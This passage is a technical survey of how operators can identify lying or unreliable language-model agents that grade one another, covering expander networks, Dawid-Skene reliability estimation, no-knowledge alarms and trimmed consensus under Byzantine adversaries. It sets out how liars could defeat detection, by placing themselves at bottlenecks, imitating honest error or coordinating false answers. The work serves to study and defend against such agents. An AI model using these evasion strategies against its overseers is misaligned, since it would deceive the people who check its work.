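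Their result uses expanders, which are networks with relatively few links but no bottlenecks. An earlier version of the paper, *Corruption Detection on Networks* (2018), contains a simple definition. Choose a small fraction δ, below 1/8. A network of n agents is a good enough expander if it meets two conditions:

- any group of at most 2δn agents has more neighbours outside the group than it has members;
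- at least one link joins any group of at least δn agents to any group of at least n/4.

If each pair of linked agents grade each other, and truthful agents outnumber untruthful ones by even one, the grades determine the types of all but a fraction δ of the agents.

The procedure first groups agents into clusters, using only the links whose two agents pass each other. Each cluster contains only one type of agent, because a truthful agent never passes a liar. Truthful neighbours always pass each other, and because the network has no bottlenecks, any two large groups of truthful agents have a link between them. Nearly all the truthful agents therefore end up in one cluster. If they have a clear majority, this cluster contains more than half of all agents, so its members must be truthful. Their grades then reveal the types of all their neighbours.

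When truthful agents have only a very narrow majority, the liars may form a second cluster of almost the same size. The grades still determine which cluster is truthful, but finding it may take an impractical amount of computation. Alon and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

The procedure classifies almost all agents and never misclassifies any. In the best expanders, where each agent exchanges grades with d others and d is at least 100, the number of truthful agents left unclassified is at most 32/d times the total number of liars, and the same limit applies to the number of liars left unclassified. If 4,000 of 10,000 agents are untruthful and d is 320, the procedure leaves at most 400 truthful agents and 400 liars unclassified, and it uses 3.2 million grades instead of 40 million. The fast version works in this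 case because it needs only about 52% of agents to be truthful at this d, and 60% are.

No method can classify everybody in such a network. The liars can occupy every position next to two agents, one truthful and one not. If all these liars fail everyone, and the two agents fail all their neighbours, nothing in the grades shows which of the two is truthful. With d at 320, each such pair takes at most 641 liars, so 4,000 liars can make at least six truthful agents indistinguishable from six liars.

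The theorem is of little use for small teams because it requires each agent to exchange grades with at least 100 others. In a team of a dozen, every agent can instead grade every other.

An honest majority is necessary even in the best network. The 2018 version includes a puzzle about a factory with 100 machines that can test one another. If exactly 51 of them work, all 51 can be found. If only 50 work, the mirror solution, in which the working and broken machines are swapped, is possible again, and no sequence of tests will identify a single working machine.

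A truthful agent has an advantage over the operator because it knows its own type. Alon and colleagues prove that truthful agents who share their findings with their neighbours can classify most of the network, even when they are in the minority. If d is 320 and about a third of all agents are truthful, those in the largest truthful cluster can correctly classify all but about 11% of the network. An outside operator would not know whether to believe them, because the liars can spread an opposite account.

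### Bottlenecks

Alon and colleagues also prove that a network with severe bottlenecks is useless for detection, even if nearly all agents are truthful. Suppose that removing a share ε of the agents splits the network into pieces that each contain at most a share ε of all agents. Then liars making up at most a share 2ε of the agents can prevent the operator from identifying even one truthful agent.

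Suppose 10,000 agents are arranged in a circle and each tests the next two. Liars take two adjacent positions at 100 evenly spaced places, which cuts the circle into 100 segments of 98 agents. They also take over one whole segment. The liars at the cuts fail everyone they test. Those in the segment of liars pass one another and fail the liars at the cuts, as truthful agents would. The test results are the same in all 100 segments, so any of them could be the segment of liars. This takes 298 liars, or about 3% of the agents. In the circle of five, each agent tests half of the others, so this attack is impossible.

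Grids and all other networks that can be drawn on paper without crossing links have the same weakness. As they grow, the share of liars needed to defeat detection shrinks towards zero. Alon and colleagues left open exactly how much expansion detection requires, with a wide gap between the networks they prove good and those they prove bad.

### Hiding liars is harder than finding truthful agents

Many operators can't redesign their networks, so Jin and colleagues asked how many liars an arbitrary network can withstand. They define a network's critical number as the smallest number of liars that can, if placed well enough, stop an operator from identifying even one truthful agent. It is 2 for a star of at least five agents, and half the agents when everyone tests everyone. The attack on the circle, which cuts the network into pieces and captures one of them, is close to the best possible in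 any network. With well-chosen cuts, it needs at most twice the critical number of liars.

The operator can defend against these liars by removing both agents in a linked pair whenever one fails the other. At least one of them is a liar, so each step removes at least as many liars as truthful agents. When no failing grades remain, the operator declares the largest remaining cluster truthful. Jin and colleagues prove that this method is correct whenever the number of liars is at most half the critical number. The operator doesn't need to know either number, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of links.

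Choosing the best positions for the liars is much harder. Jin and colleagues prove that no efficient method can always find a placement that uses at most a fixed multiple of the critical number, however large the multiple. The proof relies on the standard belief that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution and on the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about how hard it is to find small groups with few links to the rest of a network. An efficient method exists if the multiple may grow with the logarithm of the number of agents.

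The hardness result offers limited reassurance to someone who runs a team of language models, because it concerns the worst cases among large networks. In a star network, the hub is obviously the position to capture. A team of twelve has only 4,096 possible sets of liars, and a computer can check them all. Jin and colleagues warn that real networks may have low critical numbers, for example because a small group of powerful members has no outside auditors.

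### What a pass vouches for

In the Preparata model, a pass means that the tested unit works and that its own test results are reliable. This makes sense for chips, since a sound chip also tests others correctly. But if language models grade one another's answers but not one another's grading, truthful graders will pass an agent that answers well and grades falsely, and the operator will trust its verdicts. In the circle, the operator can settle the case from agent 5's verdicts because agents 3 and 4 have passed it, but their passes would show only that agent 5 answers well.

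To fit the model, agents would have to check one another's grading as well as their answers. Each verdict would also have to draw on many outputs, because a single wrong answer may be an honest mistake.

### Truthful agents that grade wrongly

When the agents are language models, the model's weakest assumption is that truthful agents never misjudge their neighbours. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language models judged feedback that other models had written on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Nothing in the study suggests that they were trying to deceive anyone. Newer models may do better.

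Two honest mistakes are enough to make the model conclude with certainty that a truthful agent is a liar. In the circle of five, suppose agents 4 and 5 both wrongly pass agent 1, and the other grades stay the same. The chain of passes from 3 to 4 to 5 still shows that 5 is truthful. Because 5 now passes agent 1, agent 1 also appears truthful, and it fails 2 and 3. The only set of at most two liars that fits the grades is now {2, 3}. The operator therefore trusts agent 1, who is lying, and rejects agent 3, who is truthful, and nothing in the grades reveals the error. If truthful graders pass a false answer 75% of the time and their errors are independent, two graders will both pass it 56% of the time.

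Alon and colleagues asked what happens if each report from a truthful agent is independently wrong with some small probability. *Noisy Corruption Detection* (Alweiss, 2019) answers this for networks in which the operator can ask the same agent about the same neighbour repeatedly, with errors independent from one answer to the next.

The operator can then ask each question many times and use the majority answer. Suppose truthful agents are wrong 20% of the time in the expander with 10,000 agents and 3.2 million grades. By Hoeffding's inequality, asking each question 103 times keeps the chance of even one wrong majority from a truthful agent below 3%. The truthful agents' majority answers are then almost certainly all correct, in which case the original theorem applies.

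In general, the number of repeats for each question grows with the logarithm of the number of agents, so the total for n agents grows as n log n. Alweiss proves that this growth is unavoidable when the truthful majority is very narrow, well below the square root of n. The liars' best strategy is to imitate honest error by telling the truth as often as truthful agents are wrong. With too few questions, some agents will by chance neither give nor receive any informative grades. Once the operator sets these agents aside, the liars may outnumber the truthful agents among the rest, and the operator can do little better than toss a coin to guess which side is truthful.

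When truthful agents have a clear majority, a fixed number of repeats is enough however large the network is. Alweiss's procedure for this case takes exponential time, but in a strong enough expander a quick alternative is to accept the majority verdict of each agent's graders. This works because most agents in such a network have a truthful majority among their graders. Liars still control the verdict on any agent whose graders are mostly liars.

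When the grades contain no noise, some agents remain unclassified, but every agent on the truthful list is truthful. With noisy grades, the procedure succeeds only with high probability, and the final lists may contain mistakes. A few agents on the truthful list may be liars, and the operator can't tell which ones.

Repetition also helps less with language models than Alweiss's theorem suggests, because it doesn't remove their biases. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges with a test-retest reliability above 0.95 and a severe bias towards answers in a particular position. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), even one of the stronger judges, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. An operator learns more by asking new questions in random order than by repeating the same question.

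Majority voting fails if truthful graders are wrong more than half the time about one type of answer. Suppose a grader passes 75% of invalid answers. If it grades the same invalid answer 25 times with independent errors, the majority verdict will be a pass more than 99% of the time. The grades are still informative if the grader passes valid answers at a different rate, such as 96%. An operator who knew both rates and set a cut-off halfway between them, as in the averaging example, could distinguish an agent that always answers correctly from one that never does using about 209 independent grades, with at most a 1% chance of error.

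*Beyond Consensus* tested two ways of dealing with lenient judges. The first let a minority of judges veto an answer, which worked better than a majority vote. In a network with liars, however, a few of them could veto every truthful agent. The second estimated the judges' biases from a small set of answers labelled by people and corrected for them. This reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback to 1.2 percentage points, about half that of the best voting method. Without the human labels, the operator would have to estimate each grader's error rates from the grades alone.

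## Estimating each grader's reliability from agreement

An operator without checked answers cannot measure graders' error rates directly, but can estimate them from how often the graders agree, provided enough graders judge the same work. Two graders who are nearly always right will nearly always agree, but if one of them is guessing, they will agree about half the time.

### Graders who judge the same outputs

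Two agents can be compared as graders if they have graded the same outputs, even if neither has graded the other. In *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation*, Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2019) describe this overlap with an interaction graph, which has a point for each grader and a link between any two who have graded the same output.

The interaction graph can be quite different from the evaluation network. In the star with four leaves, every leaf grades the hub, so each leaf has a link to the other three. Only the hub grades the leaves, so it has no links and its grades can't be compared with any others. In a circle of five where each agent grades the next two, agents 1 and 2 both grade agent 3, agents 2 and 3 both grade agent 4, and so on. The interaction graph is then a ring of five. If each agent grades only the next one, no output has two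 graders and the graph has no links.

### The product rule

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating observers' error rates when nobody knows the truth. Their model gives every item a hidden true value and every observer a table with the probability of each verdict for each true value. It also assumes conditional independence, meaning that one observer's errors are independent of another's once the true value is fixed, but language models often violate this assumption.

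The simplest version of the Dawid-Skene model replaces each table with one number, grader i's reliability s(i), which lies between −1 and 1. The grader's pass/fail verdicts are right with probability (1 + s(i))/2, whatever the true value. A grader with reliability 1 is always right, one with reliability 0 is guessing, and one with reliability −1 is always wrong.

As in the mirror example, a pass counts as +1 and a fail as −1. Let g be the correct verdict on an output. Each grader's verdict is g if the grader is right and −g if it is wrong. When two verdicts are multiplied together, g appears twice, and g² is always 1, so the unknown truth drops out. The average product is the share of outputs on which the two graders agree minus the share on which they disagree. Because their errors are independent, its expected value is

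agreement(i, j) = s(i) · s(j).

Suppose three graders have judged many of the same outputs, with these results.

| Pair | Same verdict | Different verdicts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 26% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 34% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 38% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two agreements that involve grader 1 and dividing by the third gives the square of grader 1's reliability: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Grader 1 therefore has a reliability of 0.8, and the other two have 0.6 and 0.4. These reliabilities mean that the graders are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

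The square root could also be −0.8, which gives the mirror solution again. The reliabilities are then −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, and the graders are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time.

The estimates can be noisy even when the model is correct. If each pair shares 1,000 outputs that the third grader doesn't see, the standard error of grader 1's reliability is about 0.07, or a little over 3 percentage points of accuracy. Weak graders are much harder to measure, because their agreements are close to zero. If three graders are each right 60% of the time, the same amount of data gives a standard error of about 0.14 on a reliability of 0.2.

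Once the operator has the reliabilities, the best way to judge an output is a weighted vote in which each grader's weight is log[(1 + s)/(1 − s)]. A grader that guesses gets no weight, and the verdict of a grader that is usually wrong is reversed. In the example, if graders 2 and 3 agree against grader 1, they narrowly outvote it, with odds of about 9.3 to 9. The operator can also use these votes to estimate how often each agent's own answers are right.

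A grader with a low reliability, such as 0.4, could be a liar that inverts some of its verdicts or an honest but weak grader. A strongly negative reliability is better evidence of lying, since a grader can hardly be wrong on 90% of pass/fail questions without knowing the right verdicts.

Flatterers are harder to spot with this version of the model. Suppose grader 3 in the example passes everything, and 70% of the outputs are right. Grader 1 then passes 66% of outputs and grader 2 passes 62%, so they agree with grader 3 at those rates. The table is the same, and the flatterer gets a reliability of 0.4 even though its grades carry no information. An operator would notice the problem immediately from grader 3's pass rate, but not from the agreements alone.

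### Odd and even rings

Reliability is harder to estimate for four graders in a ring than for three. Suppose grader 1 shares work with grader 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 1, and no other pair does.

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Grader 4 | Agreement on every link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Second account | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

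The two accounts rank the graders differently but produce identical agreements. Many other accounts fit too, since the operator can multiply the reliabilities of graders 1 and 3 by any factor and divide those of graders 2 and 4 by the same factor, as long as none exceeds 1. More data on the same four links would not distinguish the accounts, but adding a link between graders 1 and 3 would, because their agreement is 0.64 in the first account and 0.36 in the second.

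Ma and colleagues prove the general rule for connected interaction graphs. Unlimited data determine the reliabilities, apart from the choice of sign, if and only if the graph contains a closed loop with an odd number of links (an odd cycle).

To see why, start with grader 1's unknown reliability s and follow a loop. The next grader's reliability must be the agreement on the link divided by s. The one after that is a known number times s, and the two forms keep alternating. After an odd number of links, the calculation returns to grader 1 with an equation of the form s = k/s, which gives s² = k. After an even number of links, it returns with s = s, which says nothing. Once one reliability is known, the operator can work outwards along the links to all the others. (A grader with a reliability of exactly zero blocks the calculation, because all its agreements are zero.)

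The condition requires little overlap. Twelve graders have 66 possible pairs, but 12 well-chosen links are enough to connect them all and form an odd cycle. Any output with three graders creates a triangle, so an operator can usually meet the condition by assigning a third grader to a few outputs.

A grading scheme can also easily fail this condition by accident. The circle of five meets it because its interaction graph is a ring with five links. With six agents who each grade the next two, the ring has six links, so the reliabilities are not identifiable. If agent 1 also grades agent 4, then agents 1, 2 and 3 have all graded agent 4's work, and the triangle they form in the graph makes the reliabilities identifiable.

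The theorem makes no assumption about how many of the outputs are right. If 70% were right, we could tell the two accounts apart by the four graders' pass rates, since a grader with reliability 0.8 would pass 66% of outputs and one with 0.6 would pass 62%. But this works only if graders are equally accurate on right and wrong outputs. A slightly lenient grader would also have a higher pass rate, without being more reliable.

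With limited data, long rings give less accurate estimates than short ones because each link adds error. If all graders are equally reliable, a ring of 11 gives estimates with about twice the standard error of a triangle. Ma and colleagues tested their method on human crowd workers, many of whom shared tasks with few others. On 800 language tasks with 164 workers, 7.0% of the method's labels were wrong, compared with 10.3% for a majority vote. On web-search tasks with 177 workers, the error rates were 14.9% and 26.9%.

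### Fixing the sign

An odd cycle does not rule out the mirror solution, so Ma and colleagues assume that the reliabilities add up to more than zero.

This is an honest majority measured by total reliability rather than by the number of graders. If two graders have a reliability of 0.9 and three have −0.5, the sum is 0.3, and the method correctly rates the two as reliable. If three truthful but weak graders have 0.2 and two capable liars have −0.9, the sum is −1.2, and the method reverses every sign, rating the liars as reliable even though they are outnumbered.

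In simulations with 300 tasks and mostly positive reliabilities, the method mislabelled 0.41% of tasks, compared with 0.38% for a vote that used the true reliabilities. When most reliabilities were negative, it mislabelled 96.7%. When positive and negative reliabilities balanced, it mislabelled 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, which suggests that most runs got either almost every label right or almost every label wrong.

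*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) makes the same assumption. It fits a Dawid-Skene model to the pass/fail verdicts of language-model judges and chooses whichever of the two labellings agrees better with the majority vote.

### A jury of nine small models

With three or more possible answers, the operator can sometimes do without an assumption about the sign. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid-Skene idea to models' answers rather than to grades. Each question has K possible answers, and the paper assumes that each model gives the right one with a fixed probability. It also assumes that the models' errors are independent and that a model that is wrong is equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers.

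These probabilities are provably identifiable if K is at least 3 and at least three of the models are informative, meaning that they do better or worse than random guessing. This holds even if every model does worse than guessing.

The method uses how often pairs and triples of models agree. For example, on questions with four options, we can compare three models that are each right half the time with three that are never right.

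| | Each right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|
| A given pair gives the same answer | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| All three give the same answer | 13.9% | 11.1% |

Agreement between pairs of models does not distinguish these groups, but agreement among all three does. There is one right answer and three wrong ones, so models that are always wrong give more varied answers, and all three agree less often.

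In general, rescale each model's probability π of being right to s = (Kπ − 1)/(K − 1), so that guessing is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1. Rozza and colleagues define second-order agreement A₂ for two models and third-order agreement A₃ for three. Both measure how much the models' choices coincide after subtracting the 1/K that guessing would give each option. A₂ is proportional to the product of two reliabilities and A₃ to the product of three, so dividing one by the other leaves a single reliability with its sign:

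s(k) = K/(K − 2) · A₃(i, j, k) / A₂(i, j).

Reversing all the signs leaves A₂ unchanged but reverses the sign of A₃, which is how the formula excludes the mirror solution. With two options, there is only one way to be wrong, so right and wrong are symmetrical. A₃ is then always zero, and the formula fails.

The assumption that wrong answers are evenly spread therefore replaces the assumption that graders are mostly right. The new assumption doesn't help with pass/fail grades, which have only two values, so an operator would have to compare the agents' answers to multiple-choice questions. It also fails if liars coordinate, because three agents that always give the same false answer would look perfectly reliable. Even when the assumption holds, the signal can be weak. Distinguishing the two groups in the table by how often all three models agree, with a 1% chance of error, takes more than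 3,000 questions.

Rozza and colleagues used nine models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. They sampled eight answers from each model to each of 1,560 public benchmark questions, of which 1,440 were multiple-choice and 120 were school mathematics problems. They estimated the reliabilities on half of the questions without using the correct answers, tested the resulting weights on the other half, and repeated this for ten different splits.

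They estimated the reliabilities with expectation-maximisation (EM). The procedure starts by assuming that every model is right 60% of the time and calculates how likely each answer is to be correct. It then sets each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers that model gave. It repeats both steps with the new reliabilities until the numbers settle.

| Method | Questions answered correctly |
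|---|---|
| Majority vote, one answer per model | 63.0% |
| Equal weights, eight samples per model | 71.4% |
| Best single model | 75.0% |
| Weights from known answers, eight samples | 76.2% |
| Weights from agreement, eight samples | 76.9% |

Weights estimated from agreement did at least as well as weights based on the right answers, though the difference is not statistically significant once the uncertainty from refitting is included. The improvement over the best single model came mostly from the mathematics problems, where that model was weak and others were stronger.

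With reliability weights, a minority answer can also win. On a third of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but that answer was not the clear favourite. The majority vote got 6.2% of these questions right, mostly through ties, while the jury got 55.5%.

However, a single reliability estimate per model hides large differences between benchmarks. One model solved 74.2% of the mathematics problems but only 38.3% of the multiple-choice questions. Estimating a separate reliability for each benchmark raised the jury's overall score slightly, to 77.3%.

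The estimation can also go badly wrong. When the researchers used only one answer per model, every split had a solution that fitted the data better than the one they reported but answered only about 9% of questions correctly. This solution gave the strongest models very low reliabilities and treated an answer as less likely to be correct if they had chosen it. EM avoided this solution when it started from reliabilities of 60%, but reached it on every split when it started from 30%. The starting point can therefore bring back the assumption that the models are mostly right. The proof does not cover this case, because the possible answers included only those that some model had chosen, and because real models' errors coincide more often than they would if they were independent.

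With eight samples per model, the problem nearly disappeared. Of 250 runs from various starting points, 247 reached the good solution, which was also the best fit. An operator can check for a bad fit without an answer key by measuring how often the jury agrees with the most common answer. In groups of three models where the estimation had collapsed, the jury agreed with it on only 17% of questions, compared with about two-thirds in the other groups. Even with a good fit, the jury's confidence overstated its accuracy, averaging 99.1% when only 76.9% of its answers were right.

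None of the nine models was deliberately untruthful. The experiment shows that agreement can reveal which models are competent, but this is only part of finding out which are truthful.

### Learning an error table for each judge

On a longer grading scale, one number per grader isn't enough, because a grader may reliably recognise terrible answers but confuse good ones with excellent ones. The full Dawid-Skene model handles this with its error tables. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (Chen, Ji et al., 2025) uses such tables in LLM-PeerReview, which picks the best of several models' answers.

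They tested it with four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Every model answers each question and then scores all the answers, including its own. To reduce the effect of position, each judge reads the answers in groups of three, forwards and backwards. This gives each answer six scores from that judge, which the system averages. One version of the system takes the plain average across judges. The other uses EM to estimate each answer's true score along with an error table for each judge. An entry in the table gives the probability that the judge awards, say, a 4 when the true score is 3.

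Across four benchmarks covering factual questions, mathematics and instruction following, the version with error tables scored 67.8%, the plain average 67.4% and the best single model 62.7%. Nearly all of the gain from the tables came from a set of harder mathematics problems, where they raised the score from 69.5% to 71.0%. They slightly lowered the score on the instruction-following benchmark.

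How the judges read the answers mattered far more. In a smaller test with 200 questions per benchmark, reading answers in groups of three instead of one at a time raised the average score from 59.7% to 66.8%. The error tables did contain useful information, since judges with better tables also tended to pick better answers when they judged alone. But there were only four judges, and none was trying to mislead.

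The gain may be small partly because error tables need a lot of data. On a scale with K levels, each judge's table has K(K − 1) free parameters, which is 20 for a five-point scale and 90 for a ten-point one. The tables did not help on the instruction-following benchmark, which used a ten-point scale, while the mathematics benchmarks used a three-point scale.

Ahn (2026) tested the effect of the amount of data more directly in *AGORA*. The method uses the order of the grades, so it needs only K numbers per judge for a scale of K grades. One number measures how well the judge distinguishes better outputs from worse ones, and the others mark the quality at which it moves from each grade to the next. Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten language models and compared their combined ratings with human ratings on three benchmarks. The table shows the rank correlations for 50 items and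 for the full set.

| Method | Summaries, 50 | Summaries, 1,600 | Dialogue, 50 | Dialogue, 360 | Translation, 50 | Translation, 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Dawid-Skene tables | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

With 50 items, the full error tables did worse than the plain average on all three benchmarks, but they did better with all the items. AGORA did best in every column, though by very little on the full translation set.

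Ahn also proves, in a simplified model, that the advantage of weighting judges over taking a plain average grows with the variation in their reliability. Weighting doesn't help if the judges are equally reliable. As they differ more, the number of items needed to beat the average falls as the inverse square of the variation. This is encouraging for an operator who suspects that a few graders are much worse than the rest.

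AGORA requires every judge's reliability to be positive, however, so it cannot represent a judge that inverts its verdicts. Such a judge would probably get a weight close to zero. The operator would then ignore its grades but miss the sign that the judge may be lying.

### An alarm that does not assume independence

All of these estimates depend on assumptions about how graders make errors. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes a no-knowledge alarm that requires no such assumptions but tests for something much narrower. The operator chooses a standard, such as being right more than half the time on each kind of item, and the alarm goes off if the graders cannot all be meeting it.

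Suppose two graders each make 25 comparisons between a first and a second option. One grader prefers the first option 20 times and the other only 4 times. The operator does not know in how many comparisons the first option is better, but can check every possible number from 0 to 25.

- **The first grader** chose the second option only 5 times. To be right on more than half of the items where the second option is better, there can be at most 9 such items. The first option must then be better at least 16 times.
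- **The second grader** chose the first option only 4 times. To be right on more than half of the items where the first option is better, there can be at most 7 such items.

The number of times the first option is better can't be both at least 16 and at most 7, so at least one grader falls short, whatever the right answers are. The alarm can't show which one, because the first grader could be perfect if the first option is better 20 times, and the second could be perfect if it is better 4 times.

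This reasoning holds even if the graders copy each other or share every bias, so the alarm never goes off falsely as long as the comparisons have right answers. But the calculation has to cover every possible answer key, and it is easy to get wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel's three-label example contains such an error. One grader used the labels (first model better, second model better, tie) 5, 10 and 10 times, and the other used them 4, 18 and 3 times. If the true counts are 4, 16 and 5, both graders can be more than 50% accurate on every label, so the alarm should not have gone off.

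The simplest form of the alarm uses only each grader's totals, so it can miss obvious conflicts. If two graders each prefer the first option 10 times out of 20 but disagree on every item, their totals match and the alarm doesn't go off. A stronger form compares their verdicts item by item. In this example, exactly one of the two graders is right on each item, so they cannot both be right more than half the time on any kind of item.

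Even the stronger form misses cases that the product rule would catch. Suppose two graders disagree on 80 of 100 pass/fail verdicts. Their agreement is −0.6, and if their errors are independent, one of them is very likely wrong more than half the time. Without independence, both could be right 60% of the time, since both could be right on the 20 verdicts they share and each could be right on half of the other 80. The alarm doesn't assume independence, so it doesn't go off in this case.

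An operator who has a proposed answer key can include it as another grader in the calculation, which may expose mistakes that all the graders share. If the alarm goes off, either a grader is too unreliable or the key is wrong, and the operator needs further checks to find out which.

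## Filtering suspect neighbours in a sparse network

Every method so far relies on an operator to collect the grades and work out which agents to trust. In some networks there is no operator, and each agent sees only its neighbours' messages and has to decide which ones to ignore. An agent that ignores too few may believe a liar, but if all agents ignore too many, the network can split into groups that never correct each other.

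### Trimming and r-robust networks

*Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (Zhang and Sundaram, 2011) studies agents that know only their neighbours' values and a limit, F, on how many of those neighbours are malicious. Such agents can use trimmed averaging, in which each agent holds a number, such as its estimate of another agent's accuracy. In every round, it discards the F highest and F lowest numbers it receives and averages the rest with its own. If at most F neighbours are malicious, any false number that survives must fall between two numbers from honest neighbours.

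Trimming can also discard honest information. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a network where this happens even though every agent is honest. Suppose ten agents are split into two groups of five, and each agent is linked to everyone else in its group and to one partner in the other group. The first group starts at 0.8 and the second at 0.4. With F set to 1, every agent receives one number that differs from its own, discards it as extreme, and keeps its current value. The groups never agree, even though disconnecting the network would require removing five agents.

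A property called r-robustness prevents such a stalemate. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. The network of ten is only 1-robust, because each agent has a single neighbour outside its own group of five.

A ring of four or more agents is also only 1-robust. If we split it into two arcs of at least two agents each, no agent has more than one neighbour outside its own arc. Five fully connected agents are 3-robust, because the smaller of any two separate groups has at most two members, each with at least three neighbours outside the group. A fully connected network of n agents is n/2-robust, rounded up, and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) notes that no network of n agents can be more robust.

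If a network is (2F + 1)-robust, trimmed averaging brings all the honest agents to the same value. The five fully connected agents can therefore tolerate one liar. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) cites a proof that trimmed averaging can fail in networks that are only 2F-robust. Zhang and colleagues prove that checking robustness is intractable in general, but a team of twelve has only about 260,000 pairs of groups to check.

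Anand and Pappas (2026) tested trimming on language models in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. Fifteen honest copies of a small Llama model had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 while adversaries pushed some of them towards higher numbers and others towards lower ones. With two adversaries in a fully connected network, the honest agents agreed in one of ten trials without a filter, and in all ten when a filter removed extreme proposals before the agents saw them. The adversaries aimed for the ends of the range, where trimming works best, and agreement on any number counted as a success. Agreeing on a true answer is harder, because a false answer may not be extreme.

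### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapt trimming to written answers. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. It then repeats four steps:

1. **Exchange.** The agent sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. **Evaluate.** It scores each neighbour's answer from 0 to 1. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem itself before judging the answer.
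3. **Filter.** It looks at the neighbours that scored below its own answer and discards the lowest F of them, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. **Refine.** It reconsiders its answer in light of the remaining answers and their scores, with the option of keeping its own.

Suppose F is 2 and an agent grades its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It discards the two answers graded 0.3 and 0.1, then rereads the other two before revising its own.

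Lee and colleagues require an (F + 1)-robust network in which each agent has at most F unreliable neighbours. Every agent then has at least F + 1 neighbours, so at least one remains after filtering. A reliable agent also keeps only answers that it scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The filtering cannot split the network into isolated parts, because at least one agent's messages can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries.

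These guarantees concern scores, not correctness. Three fully connected agents, one of them a liar, are 2-robust, so they meet the condition for F = 1. If the two honest agents underrate each other's correct answers and overrate the liar's false one, each discards the other's answer and keeps the liar's. All the guarantees still hold, even though the liar is the only agent whose messages still reach everyone.

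Most experiments used seven agents: four with a strong model, two with a weak model, and one adversary. F was 3 because the weak agents also counted as unreliable. One test used four strong agents and three adversaries. The adversaries sent a weak model's answer to a different question.

The comparison method, CP-WBFT, weights each agent's answer by the confidence the agent reports in it. The adversaries always reported full confidence. The table shows the accuracy of the strong agents in a fully connected network, before discussion and after six rounds.

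| Task | Strong model | SAC | CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harder school mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 78% | 81% → 50% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 83% → 82% | 85% → 17% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 72% | 68% → 47% |
| Five commonsense benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | 53% → 56% | 53% → 38% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% → 67% | 78% → 0% |
| HMMT-25, a mathematics competition with three adversaries | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 93% | 100% → 10% |

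SAC prevented most of the damage, but discussion made the strong agents more accurate in only two of the six tests. The weak agents gained more, with their accuracy on MATH-500 rising from 42% to 55%. The comparison with CP-WBFT also gives SAC an advantage, because false claims of confidence exploit a weakness of CP-WBFT but don't affect SAC, which ignores them.

SAC performed similarly in random networks and in networks designed to reach maximum robustness with as few links as possible. However, all the seven-agent networks were 4-robust, the highest level possible, so every agent had at least four neighbours and each network had at least two-thirds of all possible links. In a test with nine agents, every network again met the (F + 1) robustness condition. The experiments therefore cannot show how much the condition matters, or how SAC performs in a sparse network.

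SAC also needs 91 calls to a language model to run seven agents for six rounds, compared with seven calls if each agent simply answers the question.

### Estimating reliability when some graders lie

Trimming can also protect the estimates of graders' reliability. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, start from the product rule, by which the agreement between two independent graders is the product of their reliabilities. Here an operator collects the grades, but many pairs of graders have no work in common, so the table of agreements is sparse. Without liars, the table is a rank-one matrix, meaning that every entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. A liar can put arbitrary values in its own row and column.

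The algorithm starts with a guess at every grader's reliability and improves it in rounds. For each grader j who shares work with grader i, it estimates i's reliability by dividing the agreement between i and j by j's current reliability. It discards up to F of the estimates above i's current value and up to F of those below it, then averages the rest. It does the same for every grader and repeats until the values settle. It uses only the size of each agreement and determines the signs in a separate step at the end.

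Suppose grader 1 has a true reliability of 0.8 and shares work with three honest graders and one liar. For simplicity, assume the current values for the honest graders are correct.

| Partner | Partner's current reliability | Agreement with grader 1 | Estimate for grader 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Honest | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| Liar | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

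A plain average would put grader 1 at 0.625. Discarding the lowest estimate restores 0.8.

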